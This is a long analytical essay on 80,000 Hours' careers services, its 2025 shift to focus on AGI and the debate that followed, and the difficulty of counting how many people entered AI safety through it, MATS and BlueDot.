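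In *AI uplift for careers*, 80,000 Hours describes the bot as experimental and admits that its answers are sometimes poorly calibrated. This matters more for careers than for most chatbot topics, because a user might leave a job after getting an overconfident answer about their chances. The bot also can't vouch for anyone, whereas a human adviser who introduces someone to a hiring manager puts some of their own reputation behind that person.

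### How headhunting turns a request into a list

80,000 Hours ran a headhunting service from 2018 until January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective and the team was running too many programmes. It restarted the service in 2023. By then it knew more people, AI safety had more jobs to fill, and the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon made quick results more valuable. An earlier notice, 80,000 Hours' *Expression of interest*, describes the service as using the advisers' network to find candidates, so an advising call with no immediate result might still lead to a job later.

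A search begins when a hiring manager describes the role and the sort of person they want. An AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates and produces a first list, which a human headhunter refines using the hiring manager's feedback, as 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist* explains. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours said that it didn't pitch jobs to candidates or help to assess them, as a commercial headhunter might, so the employer has to do both.

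Each search originally took two to five hours of human work. In late April 2025, 80,000 Hours launched an automated version in which a person only had to check the list, which could take as little as five minutes. The team delivered 100 searches that quarter, more than double its previous record of 47. It wasn't sure, though, how the automated lists compared with those people had made, and it still sifted some by hand.

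By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours had decided to focus instead on searches by humans with AI assistance, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. It also expected to learn things that would improve the automated tool. A 2026 advertisement for headhunters on the jobs site Escape the City gives two to five hours per search, the same as before automation. Headhunters now spend that time talking to hiring managers and choosing between candidates the software has found.

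The team hasn't had to run fewer searches to do this. De Santis reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026, compared with 129 in all of 2024. Even so, the team was getting more requests than it could handle.

### Fellowships as a source of candidates

Searches miss many of the right people because they aren't in the database. De Santis wrote in August 2026 that roughly half of the people eventually hired for the roles in question had never been in it. For the highest-priority searches, the share is closer to two thirds, according to a longer version of the advertisement on Escape the City.

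The longer version also estimates a one in six chance that the person who gets the job was among the candidates 80,000 Hours sent. If half of all hires are in the database and one in six is on the list, the headhunters are picking out only about a third of the hires they could have found. 80,000 Hours says this can happen because it doesn't know enough about someone's experience, strengths or interests to recognise the fit. Adding more people to the database wouldn't by itself fix that. One in six is still respectable for a single source of candidates, especially as the employer may also be advertising publicly and asking its contacts.

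This is why 80,000 Hours wants partnerships with fellowships. In August it advertised for a Talent Database Lead to arrange them, improve its information on candidates, and set standards for using their data responsibly. Fellowships are an obvious source of candidates because their staff have selected people for ability and watched them work for months. A research manager at MATS could know far more about a fellow than an adviser learns in one call.

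MATS could then send fellows to 80,000 Hours, whose headhunters would recommend them to employers, rather than 80,000 Hours sending readers to MATS. These fellows might never have read an 80,000 Hours article or listened to its podcast. Anyone counting the people 80,000 Hours has helped into AI safety jobs would need to separate these fellows from the readers it originally sent to MATS, though some people will belong to both groups.

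## The 2025 decision to focus on AI, with the cases for and against

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on AGI, which is why its advisers and job board now set a higher bar for work outside AI. 80000_Hours (the organisation's forum account) and Bowerman (2025) explained the decision on the EA Forum in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Staff then answered readers in the comments for several days, and many of those readers thought the decision was a mistake.

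### What 80,000 Hours announced

80,000 Hours said it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It expected to publish no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Old articles and podcast episodes on other subjects would stay online but might become less prominent, and the job board would still list roles unrelated to AGI. It would also do less to build the EA community and conduct little or no research into careers in other causes.

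Under the new focus, staff judge a piece of work by how much it would help AI go better rather than how closely it relates to AI, so an article on engineered pandemics can qualify. 80,000 Hours thought most of the very best careers were in AI, but that a particular person might still do more good elsewhere.

Two weeks later Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, posted tentative plans for each programme:

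| Programme | Before the decision | Plan in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About 40% of main-feed content on AI over two years | About 80% of episodes on AI |
| Website | New articles on many problems | New articles only if they bear on AGI |
| Advising | Already favoured people interested in AI | Much the same people, with perhaps a higher bar |
| Headhunting | Already mostly AI | No change |
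| Video | Only just starting | Topics relevant to AGI |

The change was largest in work such as writing, where time spent on other topics can't be spent on AI. It was smaller for the job board, because adding a global health vacancy takes little time away from finding AI vacancies. New visitors to the website would still start with the career guide, a general introduction to doing good through work, but 80,000 Hours was considering a second starting point for people who already wanted to help with AI.

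Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, wrote that only about 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, which she didn't think matched the urgency the team felt. She had loved making episodes on invertebrate welfare and global health and was sad there would be fewer of them.

### The argument for the decision

80,000 Hours argues that it should focus on AI because AGI may come soon, people can influence how it goes if they act before laws and norms settle, and few people are working on the risks. It also says it doesn't have enough staff to cover AI properly while covering everything else.

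The original announcement supported the claim about timing with a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might limit AI's growth, and the views of people inside AI companies. David Mathers, a commenter who admired the decision, objected strongly to the Metaculus forecast. An AI system could satisfy the forecast's criteria by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. None of this shows that it could do an office worker's job for weeks at a time, or learn a new task as quickly as a person.

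Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. His colleague Cody Fenwick said the forecast date had moved from around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later. Internally, 80,000 Hours was using Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, which requires AI to perform at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Bowerman added that AI could start to matter strategically before it reached that level, for example by automating AI research.

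The premise about influence has held up fairly well. In November 2026, after the US midterm elections, Rob Wiblin, another podcast host, argued in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could still shape AI in several ways. He thinks a strong standalone bill will be hard to pass, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. But he sees support in both parties for narrower measures, such as stopping the theft of AI models and tightening controls on chip exports. So people could still influence the law twenty months after the announcement, which also suggests 80,000 Hours could have given a few months' notice without missing its chance to have influence.

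The small number of people working on AI risk matters only if extra people can help. 80,000 Hours now lists tractability as a separate premise, arguing that more people can help because laws and institutions are still forming.

Geoffrey Miller, who considers AI risk at least as urgent as 80,000 Hours does, disputed this. He saw no credible way to make AGI go well and thought that sending safety-minded people to AI companies had mostly improved the companies' image. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop AGI altogether. Arden Koehler, who led the website team, replied that she and her colleagues were much less pessimistic about AGI. She said that working out how to pause it would fall within the new focus, but she doubted the world would halt such a commercially exciting technology.

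The premise about staff time is the most likely to have changed. 80,000 Hours has far more people than it did in 2024, so it could more easily spare a writer for other subjects. That writer might still do more good on AI, but this becomes less obvious as the AI section grows and the articles on other causes go out of date.

### If AGI takes longer

The announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, originally called AGI by 2030 plausible. According to a footnote in the website version, 80,000 Hours kept this wording through January 2026, then changed it to "within the next decade". It still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but thinks it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. It gives each period a probability below 50%.

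Other statements from 80,000 Hours give different impressions of how soon transformative AI might arrive. In its May 2026 strategy, it described AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive work as "likely by 2040", an estimate it kept deliberately conservative, according to a footnote, so the document wouldn't quickly become outdated. Six months later, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez warned that superintelligence might be a year or two away and that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. These claims concern different events, and Rodriguez was giving her own view, but a reader deciding whether to leave a job this month would reasonably want to know which one to plan around.

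How urgently someone should switch to AI safety depends heavily on how much time remains. Rodriguez borrows a calculation from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders. If switching takes three months and only a year remains, a person gets nine useful months, so waiting one month loses more than 10% of them. If the deadline were the end of 2035, waiting a month would lose about 1%. AI might be the better cause in both cases, but someone with nine years could sensibly finish a project or do a PhD first.

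Longer timelines weaken 80,000 Hours' case for moving quickly more than its case for prioritising AI. If AGI arrives in 2033, someone who discovers the website through an article on factory farming has several years to become interested in AI, and there is time to build a separate organisation. The January revision is too small to justify reversing the decision, especially as 80,000 Hours still thinks AGI by 2030 is plausible. It does, however, strengthen the argument of critics who agreed with prioritising AI but objected to how 80,000 Hours made the change.

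### Losing a broad way into effective altruism

The most upvoted critical comment came from a user called Rockwell, who found the new direction valuable and even exciting but objected to losing a careers service that covered many causes. The service had thirteen years of refinement, a well-known name and a strong position in search results, and Rockwell argued that smaller projects couldn't replace it quickly. Rockwell also pointed out that if AGI were five years away, the world would need nuclear and biosecurity specialists to do their best work now, whether or not those specialists believed the forecasts.

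Some critics thought the broad approach would be better even for AI. Romain Barbe had found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good at work, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a website about AI careers. He later became convinced by the arguments about existential risk, managed the French translation of the career guide, and gave the largest share of his donations to AI. His example is persuasive, but it is only one case, and people whom a more urgent AI website might have attracted were unlikely to be among the commenters.

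Bowerman replied that 80,000 Hours exists to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. Nick Laing, who works in global development, answered that it brings in a great many people anyway. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink but hoped to attract new groups, such as older people who respond to urgency. She argued that a smaller audience could still do more good because some careers have much more impact than others. Her colleague Chana Messinger also supported the change but worried about losing newcomers, so the two sides disagreed mostly about how large the downside would be.

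Jakob Lohmar argued against the change on the grounds that at least one EA organisation should give careers advice across causes, and 80,000 Hours is the best candidate. A commenter called Jason countered that at least one organisation should give excellent advice on AI careers right now, and 80,000 Hours may be the only one that can start quickly. Both arguments are reasonable, and the dispute depends on which gap another organisation could fill more easily.

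In the short run, nobody was ready to take over general careers advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it would keep promoting EA principles without favouring one cause. But Zach Robinson, its chief executive, didn't think the Centre was the right place for careers articles and advising, because it had few staff or systems for them. He hoped Probably Good would take on much of this work. The Centre has since expanded its opportunities board, which is more helpful to people who already know what they want to do than to those who are still deciding.

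### Losing trust as a neutral adviser

Noah Birnbaum helped run an EA group at the University of Chicago. At the end of its introductory fellowship (an EA discussion programme, not an AI safety fellowship), the group asked participants to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours. The organisers were already uncomfortable with this, because they were presenting the calls as good for every kind of EA career when 80,000 Hours leaned heavily towards AI. After the announcement, Birnbaum expected to stop asking participants to sign up.

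Messinger hoped the new arrangement would at least be more straightforward, since people could decide for themselves whether they wanted advice from an organisation with this priority. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda agreed, and thought it was far better to be honest about where the advice led than to only appear open. But Laing thought that sending an undecided student to 80,000 Hours would now be something of a bait and switch, since everything it offered led to AI.

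Part of the confusion is over the word "neutral". 80,000 Hours calls itself cause-neutral because it would change its priorities if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. A student might instead expect a neutral adviser to help them act on their own priorities. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, asked which of these 80,000 Hours was trying to do. Koehler had already more or less answered this when she told another critic that a cause-impartial organisation should prioritise the problems it thinks most pressing and tell its audience why.

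80,000 Hours never offered the second kind of neutrality, because its advisers were never equally enthusiastic about every career. Nanda is right that it's better to be open about this, but Birnbaum's students still need somewhere else to go for advice. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested that groups offer a list of advising services and keep using the career guide with caveats about its focus. That should work for most groups, provided the other services have enough advisers.

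### The lack of notice

In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a newcomer writing as BiologyTranslated thought the change might well be justified but complained about the lack of public consultation or warning. 80,000 Hours' coaching had helped them move from clinical medicine towards biosecurity. The newcomer worried that students starting now would feel pressured into AI, and that introductory courses relying on 80,000 Hours' articles would suffer if links broke or pages moved.

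One commenter asked what a few months' warning would have achieved, apart from making the news less of a shock. BiologyTranslated answered that other careers organisations could have prepared to take over, and university groups could have found alternatives. In another reply, a commenter said the announcement formalised what had long been true and welcomed its blunt honesty. This made BiologyTranslated slightly more inclined to think that 80,000 Hours had handled it well.

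80,000 Hours defended itself by saying that it had published the strategy partly so that others could assess it and coordinate around it. Messinger also found it reassuring that the organisation had been talking about such a change for more than a year. But after that long, it could probably have taken another two months to warn people. An independent charity doesn't owe EA Forum users a vote on its strategy, but giving notice would have caused it little trouble and helped the organisations it hoped would fill the gaps.

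Laing had complained that the post was upbeat and, oddly, did not mention the people it would hurt. Staff readily accepted this criticism of its tone. Bowerman apologised and said he wished he had done more to soften the blow. Koehler, who had reviewed the draft mainly for clarity, wished she had also made it show more awareness of the downsides.

### A separate brand for AI

Håkon Harnes suggested that 80,000 Hours keep its established name for broad careers advice and create a separate brand or group for AI. This would avoid confusing readers who found old articles about many causes alongside a new message about AI. It would also protect the organisation's reputation if AI stalled at an impressive but not transformative level.

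Koehler said staff weren't considering a new organisation, because it would take a lot of work and the change felt urgent. They were still considering a second website, but she leaned weakly against it. She thought 80,000 Hours was claiming to give people the key information for a high-impact career on its existing site while saying far too little there about short timelines and the variety of risks from AI. A separate site wouldn't fix that. Fenwick added that 80,000 Hours had no self-contained non-AI division to spin off.

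Koehler admitted that slow AI progress could embarrass 80,000 Hours, but said she would still feel good about having expressed its uncertain views honestly. Another commenter noted that critics rarely mention the possibility that 80,000 Hours gains credibility for having been right early. Barnes's surprise at AI's progress in 2026 suggests that events since then have fit Koehler's view better than the stalling scenario.

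The best evidence for a separate brand is AI in Context, a YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours launched in July 2025 with its own name and host. 80,000 Hours reports that the first long video had over three million views within a month and that the channel soon had more than three times as many subscribers as the main 80,000 Hours channel. A new AI brand could therefore find an audience quickly, at least on YouTube, where people will watch a good video without knowing who made it. They're likely to be warier of careers advice from an unfamiliar name. This also wasn't the arrangement Harnes wanted, because 80,000 Hours focused both the new brand and the old one on AI.

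One commenter, David Reinstein, worried that 80,000 Hours might not change its name and message enough. If donors and founders believe it still gives careers advice on global health, they may not start a replacement. This is a good reason for 80,000 Hours to keep pointing people elsewhere, as its job board now does.

### Conditions for changing course

80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. One commenter asked when this would happen, whether the signs would be public, and how likely 80,000 Hours thought it was that the decision was a mistake. Another, untanglerfish, wanted 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Neither commenter got a reply in the thread.

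Elsewhere in the comments, Fenwick promised that staff would watch for unexpected downsides and check whether events matched their expectations. The promise is sincere but vague. On its website, 80,000 Hours still says it is planning the list of signs, and it sets a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its overall approach.

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours revised its expectations in a way that weakens the case for urgency, but kept the same strategy. That was probably reasonable for a shift of this size, but it shows why critics wanted something more specific. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether moving the most likely period to 2035–2040 would have changed the strategy. Fixed conditions have their own problems, since investment can fall for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities and benchmarks go out of date. 80,000 Hours could still publish provisional conditions and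 explain any later changes.

### Whether the comparison of causes is over

One commenter, zdgroff, works on AI full-time and thinks it is probably the top problem, but still found the announcement disappointing. The commenter argued that central EA organisations should allow for being wrong about the top cause. In zdgroff's view, shorter timelines didn't obviously make AGI more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and ranking that risk above problems such as factory farming may depend on "fanatical" reasoning, in which a tiny chance of affecting an enormous future outweighs everything else.

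Koehler replied that AI was 80,000 Hours' best guess, but not certain or obvious. She thought the risks were high enough that people could prioritise them without holding fanatical views, though they might need to care somewhat about future people. Messinger wanted organisations to act on what they believe while remembering that they could be wrong.

Many people in EA like to describe it as a question about how to do the most good, but to Plaut the announcement felt as if 80,000 Hours had found the answer. Fenwick replied to similar concerns that the career guide would still take readers through choosing a cause for themselves. The guide does help, but 80,000 Hours also said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI. Even if it keeps an open mind, it is now less likely to notice if someone discovers an unusually good way to work on pandemics that has no connection to AI.

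A commenter called JWS suggested that the podcast interview more thoughtful sceptics, such as the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet. Without such interviews, the change might look to outsiders like a group of people who already agreed becoming more confident. The interviews would take fewer resources than restoring a whole research programme, and would fit the new focus because they are about AI.

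80,000 Hours has since sounded more certain in public, at least in places. In 2025 it expected some people to do more good outside AI. In November 2026, Rodriguez said she no longer thought there was much uncertainty about what was most important to work on. She asked people in other causes, including those saving children's lives, to make a plan that week and apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She acknowledged that this was painful to ask, that they might face repeated rejection, and that many people drop out once they see how much work a move takes. Rodriguez was speaking as one host, but Plaut might understandably feel vindicated.

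### What had changed by late 2026

Some of the content shifted towards AI even more than planned. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists twelve newsletter posts between 24 September and 30 November, all about AI. This covers only the newsletter, so it doesn't show that the podcast has exceeded its 80% target. Several of the posts are closer to political commentary than careers advice, on subjects such as how to slow AI development and how China gets American chips. Rodriguez now wants people to press AI companies to slow down, which is closer to what Miller had asked for, though she also wants people to join those companies.

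80,000 Hours added a section on AI and new problem profiles to its website. It hired three more writer-researchers in the second half of 2025 and doubled its video team's primary staff to four. The podcast team has become the "studio" and, De Santis reports, has four hosts. The career guide is the clearest surviving example of the older, broader approach. Its new edition, scheduled for May 2026, adds two chapters on AI but is still a general book about fulfilling, high-impact work.

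80,000 Hours also tried to become faster. It gave staff weekly talks and discussion groups on AI, along with better AI tools, and now lists a "fast, innovative, AI-focused" culture among its values. It thought energy and excitement had increased after the decision, but admitted that the review in which it said so was more positive than a longer one would have been. People who disliked the change may also have left or never applied.

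80,000 Hours now regrets having grown so slowly. In a May 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, it blamed too much caution about hiring and several changes of chief executive. It plans to keep expanding. So far, it has used its additional staff to do more on AI rather than return to other causes.

The services changed more in how they work than in whom they favour, because advisers and headhunters had already focused on AI. They now use more automation and approach promising people directly more often. 80,000 Hours has also begun writing for some of the new audiences Koehler hoped for. *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* encourages people to apply their marketing, operations or government experience to AI safety. Its writer used to write and edit work about religion and medieval history. The article does not show how many people with such backgrounds have moved into AI safety.

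### The facts that would help settle it

The two sides disagree partly about what 80,000 Hours owes the EA community, which data can't settle, and partly about three questions of fact.

The case for the decision depends partly on how many people 80,000 Hours helps move into AI safety. It claims on its *About* page to have supported more than 1,000 people in shifting their careers towards AI risk. Doing more of the same could be worth a large sacrifice elsewhere if most of them got jobs or fellowships with its help, but it's worth much less if many only read some articles while changing careers.

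Another question is whether the people 80,000 Hours sends to AI safety courses and fellowships would have found them anyway. The 2025 decision may have made this more likely, because a website that leads with AI will tend to attract people who already care about AI. 80,000 Hours could then send more people to BlueDot and MATS while making less difference to each person.

Finally, the effect of the decision depends on which audiences 80,000 Hours has gained or lost. Suppose the old website led 100 people a year into AI safety, 40 of whom first came because of another cause. If the new website loses half of those 40, it has to bring in 20 other people who wouldn't have entered AI safety without it to make up for the loss.

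## How many people have entered through 80,000 Hours

Nobody seems to have a full count of the people who entered AI safety through 80,000 Hours, partly because "through" can mean three things. An article or podcast episode may have first interested someone in AI safety, 80,000 Hours may have told someone already interested that a programme existed, or its job board may have supplied the listing someone applied from. One person can fit all three descriptions, and each available figure covers a different mix of them.

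### How the same person can count once, twice or not at all

Maya, an invented applicant, is studying physics and expects to go into climate modelling. She listens to a few episodes of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, reads the problem profile on power-seeking AI, and decides she would rather work on that. She joins the AI safety group at her university. A year later the group's organiser posts a link to a fellowship, and Maya applies on its website. On the form, under how she heard of the programme, she ticks "student group".

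The fellowship's staff have no sign that 80,000 Hours influenced Maya, and 80,000 Hours doesn't know either, because she never used its job board. But when a funder later asks her to list the four biggest influences on her career, she puts the 80,000 Hours podcast first, and both this answer and her earlier one are honest.

Now suppose an engineer who has worked on AI safety for years sees the same fellowship on the job board. He ticks "80,000 Hours" on the form, and if he gets in and reports it, 80,000 Hours records a placement, its term for a position it knows it helped someone find. He doesn't mention 80,000 Hours in the funder's survey because he was already in the field. Adding up the form, the placement count and the survey would credit 80,000 Hours with three entrants, when there were only two people and one of them had entered the field long before.

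Real careers are even harder to attribute to a single source. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collects accounts from people who now work on AI risk. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at the same funder, found 80,000 Hours before university while searching the internet for careers advice. She then got involved in Oxford's EA group, argued about AI safety with friends there, and applied for the ERA fellowship because someone in the group told her to. Asked what had mattered most, she mentioned the people in Oxford and a later fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A fellowship form or a question about influences might have missed 80,000 Hours, even though it came first.

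Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, doesn't fit any of the three meanings very well. He came across LessWrong and effective altruism as a teenager, and by university he knew about AI safety but found it "kind of weird and vague". In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours, which left him thinking he had been too perfectionist about his career decision. The adviser also connected him with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't got round to contacting. He later did a year of AI safety internships instead of going into finance. 80,000 Hours features him on its site as a plan change, which seems fair, though in his account the call didn't introduce him to the subject or send him to a particular programme.

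The third meaning is the easiest to recognise. In Open Philanthropy's *Nine team members share how they found their way to effective philanthropy*, a staff member describes working in private-sector IT and finding the funder's IT Lead vacancy at the top of the 80,000 Hours job board. They became enthusiastic about Open Philanthropy's approach to AI safety afterwards, while exploring its website. This is clearly a placement, but whether someone who runs a funder's IT has "entered AI safety" depends on how broadly one defines the field.

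### Clicks and placements on the job board

The most concrete figures are for the job board. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said it knew of 142 people who, in 2024, took up opportunities they had found on the board. Visitors clicked on vacancies 961,519 times that year, or about 6,800 times for each known placement. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements may be up to three times as high, because it hears about them late and many people never report back. Even with 426 placements, there would be about 2,300 clicks for each one.

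This makes the job board look worse than it is. Job seekers click on plenty of vacancies they never apply for, and some visitors are only curious. If each visitor clicked on 50 vacancies over the year (an invented number), the clicks would come from about 19,000 people, and between 0.7% and 2.2% of them would have found something through the board. That's still a small share, but these jobs are competitive and many visitors will have found work elsewhere.

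Clicks have also grown much faster than the number of vacancies:

| Year | Vacancies | Clicks | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

The average listing therefore got more than twice as much attention in 2024 as in 2020. An employer with one job to fill will hire only one person however many people click, so placements can't keep pace with clicks indefinitely. Comparing placements with vacancies is more informative. The 142 known placements are one for every 39 vacancies published, and 426 placements would be one for every 13. These ratios are rough, because a single fellowship listing can cover dozens of places.

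The 142 isn't a count of entrants to AI safety, either. The job board also listed roles outside AI, and the total includes opportunities such as volunteer projects and grants. Some people who took AI safety jobs will have moved from other AI safety jobs. Excluding these groups would lower the number, while adding unreported placements would raise it. 80,000 Hours' review doesn't give enough detail to tell which adjustment is larger.

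By the time of the review, 80,000 Hours knew of 40 people who had found opportunities through the board in 2025. The apparent sharp fall probably isn't real, because the year was only partly over, hiring takes months, and 80,000 Hours often hears about a placement well after the person starts.

The other careers services add less to the count. 80,000 Hours' headhunters had run 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 placements that a search had some effect on, about one for every 20 searches. The review's regular measures of advising are applications, calls and a usefulness rating, which averaged 6.03 out of 7 in 2024. A call can be useful without leading anyone into the field, and Nanda's example suggests results may take a year or more to appear.

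### What employers told 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours later asked 91 organisations how useful its job board was for finding candidates. It learned of around 181 new placements this way, according to its update on the second half of 2025. "New" seems to mean new to 80,000 Hours, since the update doesn't say that everyone started in 2025. The two figures therefore shouldn't be read as growth from 142 to 181.

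The 181 placements support 80,000 Hours' suspicion that it had been missing a lot, since one round of questions to employers turned up more placements than it had known about for the whole of 2024. Employers are probably a better source than job seekers, because they have hiring records and 80,000 Hours can go back to the same organisations each time. But an employer only knows where a candidate found the listing, so it would correctly report our experienced engineer but miss Maya.

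Of the 91 organisations, 45 gave usable answers to a question about their best applicants. At these organisations, about 20.8% of top candidates came from the job board. Some of them will have lost out to someone else or turned down an offer, so the figure doesn't measure hires. The organisations that could answer may also be the ones that pay most attention to the board, which would make the figure too high for employers in general.

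Employers also reported more weak candidates from the board than in 2024, which 80,000 Hours calls "some quality dilution". Suppose a charity used to get 50 applicants from the board, five of them strong, and now gets 100, still with five strong ones. It has twice as many applications to read to find the same number of strong candidates. Most employers don't seem to mind much so far, as the median satisfaction score stayed at 8 out of 10.

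In its chart of placements from 2018 to 2025, 80,000 Hours counts MATS and the Horizon Fellowship as "other placements", along with other fellowships, contractor roles, volunteer positions and scholarships. The category's total is therefore only an upper limit on the number of MATS fellows 80,000 Hours knows came from its job board, and the real number could be far lower. It would help if 80,000 Hours listed each fellowship separately.

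Courses are even harder to find in the figures, because 80,000 Hours doesn't mention them in its description of the category. Someone who discovers a BlueDot course on the job board's collections page may not count as a placement. Leaving a 30-hour course out of a record of jobs would be reasonable, but the placement figures could then miss the most common first step into AI safety training.

### What MATS and BlueDot know about their applicants

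The training programmes could fill much of this gap by asking applicants whether they came through 80,000 Hours, but there seems to be no public figure for the share of MATS applicants or fellows, or of BlueDot students, who say they did. BlueDot has mentioned getting many applications for paid work as project judges through the 80,000 Hours newsletter. This shows that newsletter readers will respond to an advertisement from BlueDot, but not how many of them take its courses.

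The most detailed material on MATS applicants is *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis*, an unsigned collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It uses applications, mentors' evaluations and an alumni survey, and it makes recommendations for the next cohort, so it is probably an internal working paper by MATS staff or someone working with them. Because its authorship is uncertain, its figures deserve less weight than those MATS has issued under its own name.

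According to these analyses, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. The nine analyses in *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* cover subjects such as references, AI-written applications and the number of research streams people applied to, but none covers how applicants heard of MATS. About a quarter of applicants had applied before, which would complicate even a well-kept record of how people heard of it. Someone who found MATS on the job board in 2024 and applied again in 2026 might truthfully say that they already knew about it.

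MATS asked applicants about earlier involvement in AI safety, which could have shown how many had taken a BlueDot course, but *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports an error in the form. People who said they had been on a research programme got the follow-up questions about courses, and people who said they had taken a course got the ones about research programmes. The follow-up answers are therefore unreliable except from applicants who ticked both.

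MATS could learn most of what outsiders want to know by asking applicants three short questions: what first interested you in AI safety, how did you learn about this programme, and where did you find the page you applied from? Maya would mention 80,000 Hours in her first answer and the student group in the others. With 2,200 applicants in one round, MATS could get a useful estimate even if many people skipped the questions, and it could compare accepted applicants' answers with everyone else's.

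### How else people find MATS

MATS has never depended on 80,000 Hours alone. Its pilot had no open applications. Ryan Kidd, who now helps run MATS and was one of about five people to complete the pilot, said on The Cognitive Revolution episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that participants were nominated from the course that became BlueDot's. None of them could have applied through the 80,000 Hours job board, though 80,000 Hours may have interested some of them in AI safety.

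MATS later advertised more widely. It publicised its summer 2023 cohort with a Twitter post and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, according to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*. MATS staff had expected this to lower the average quality of applicants, but hadn't yet seen a large influx from these sources. They also put more effort into AI safety student groups, which had recently grown.

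At that stage MATS relied on the wider AI safety community to reach more senior researchers, but didn't think the community was doing this well enough. About 10% of its fellows were postdocs, and it wanted more. 80,000 Hours might help to fill this gap, particularly now that its advisers approach promising people directly.

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast with no formal connection to 80,000 Hours. The show gave listeners a dedicated link to MATS's website, so MATS can probably tell how many visitors came from it. MATS could track visitors from 80,000 Hours' job board the same way, if it doesn't already. A dedicated link would still miss listeners who heard about MATS on a podcast and searched for it later.

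Some people reach MATS mainly through friends and student groups. Adam Kaufman, also quoted in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group and made most of his close friends there. He applied to MATS after talking to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat, did the fellowship at Redwood, and stayed on to work there. He doesn't mention 80,000 Hours in his account. The reading group used the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, so he too came through a course.

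### What people in the field say influenced them

Surveys by funders come closer to measuring the first meaning, because they ask people how they ended up in their careers. Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people between September and November 2020, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future and includes AI safety. According to Eli Rose's write-up on the EA Forum, the survey was by invitation and mostly went to people whom staff or their advisers knew and considered especially promising.

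The survey asked about 34 organisations, writers and groups by name. 80,000 Hours was among the few that scored highest on several measures of influence, alongside the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Open Philanthropy didn't publish an exact share for each, partly because it didn't want to rank them publicly.

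These results are old, since Rose thinks most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018, before MATS existed. They also leave out most people who started towards this sort of work and then gave up. This omission isn't serious when counting those who entered, but it would be a serious problem for estimating how often 80,000 Hours' advice works.

Coefficient Giving, the same funder under its new name, ran a similar survey in 2023 and has published percentages. It surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or fairly likely to, including staff at AI companies and promising people early in their careers. An open-ended question asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers. Of 329 respondents, 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours. Only university groups were named more often, at 25%, while 12% named Effective Altruism Global conferences and 11% named Yudkowsky's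 writing.

This result is more convincing because the question was open-ended. Respondents could have written "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", and a fifth of them still named 80,000 Hours. But they may have thought of it more readily than other people would, because Coefficient Giving found some of them through organisations that recruit people into the field, and they knew that a funder of those organisations was asking. Coefficient Giving says it tries to correct for such effects in its own use of the data.

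Just 2% of respondents named MATS, and 2% named the online AI Safety Fundamentals course. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had just begun and had taken very few people, so it doesn't show that 80,000 Hours is ten times as important as MATS. The categories also overlap, because a student might join a university group after reading 80,000 Hours, or have a call with 80,000 Hours because the group suggested it.

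Coefficient Giving also found that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation it was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* appears to cite the same result as "over 60%" to support its claim that active efforts to build the field have made it grow. This slightly overstates the figure and describes all the respondents as people in the field, when some were only likely to join it. More importantly, the 60% covers everything from student groups to conferences, so it doesn't show 80,000 Hours' own share.

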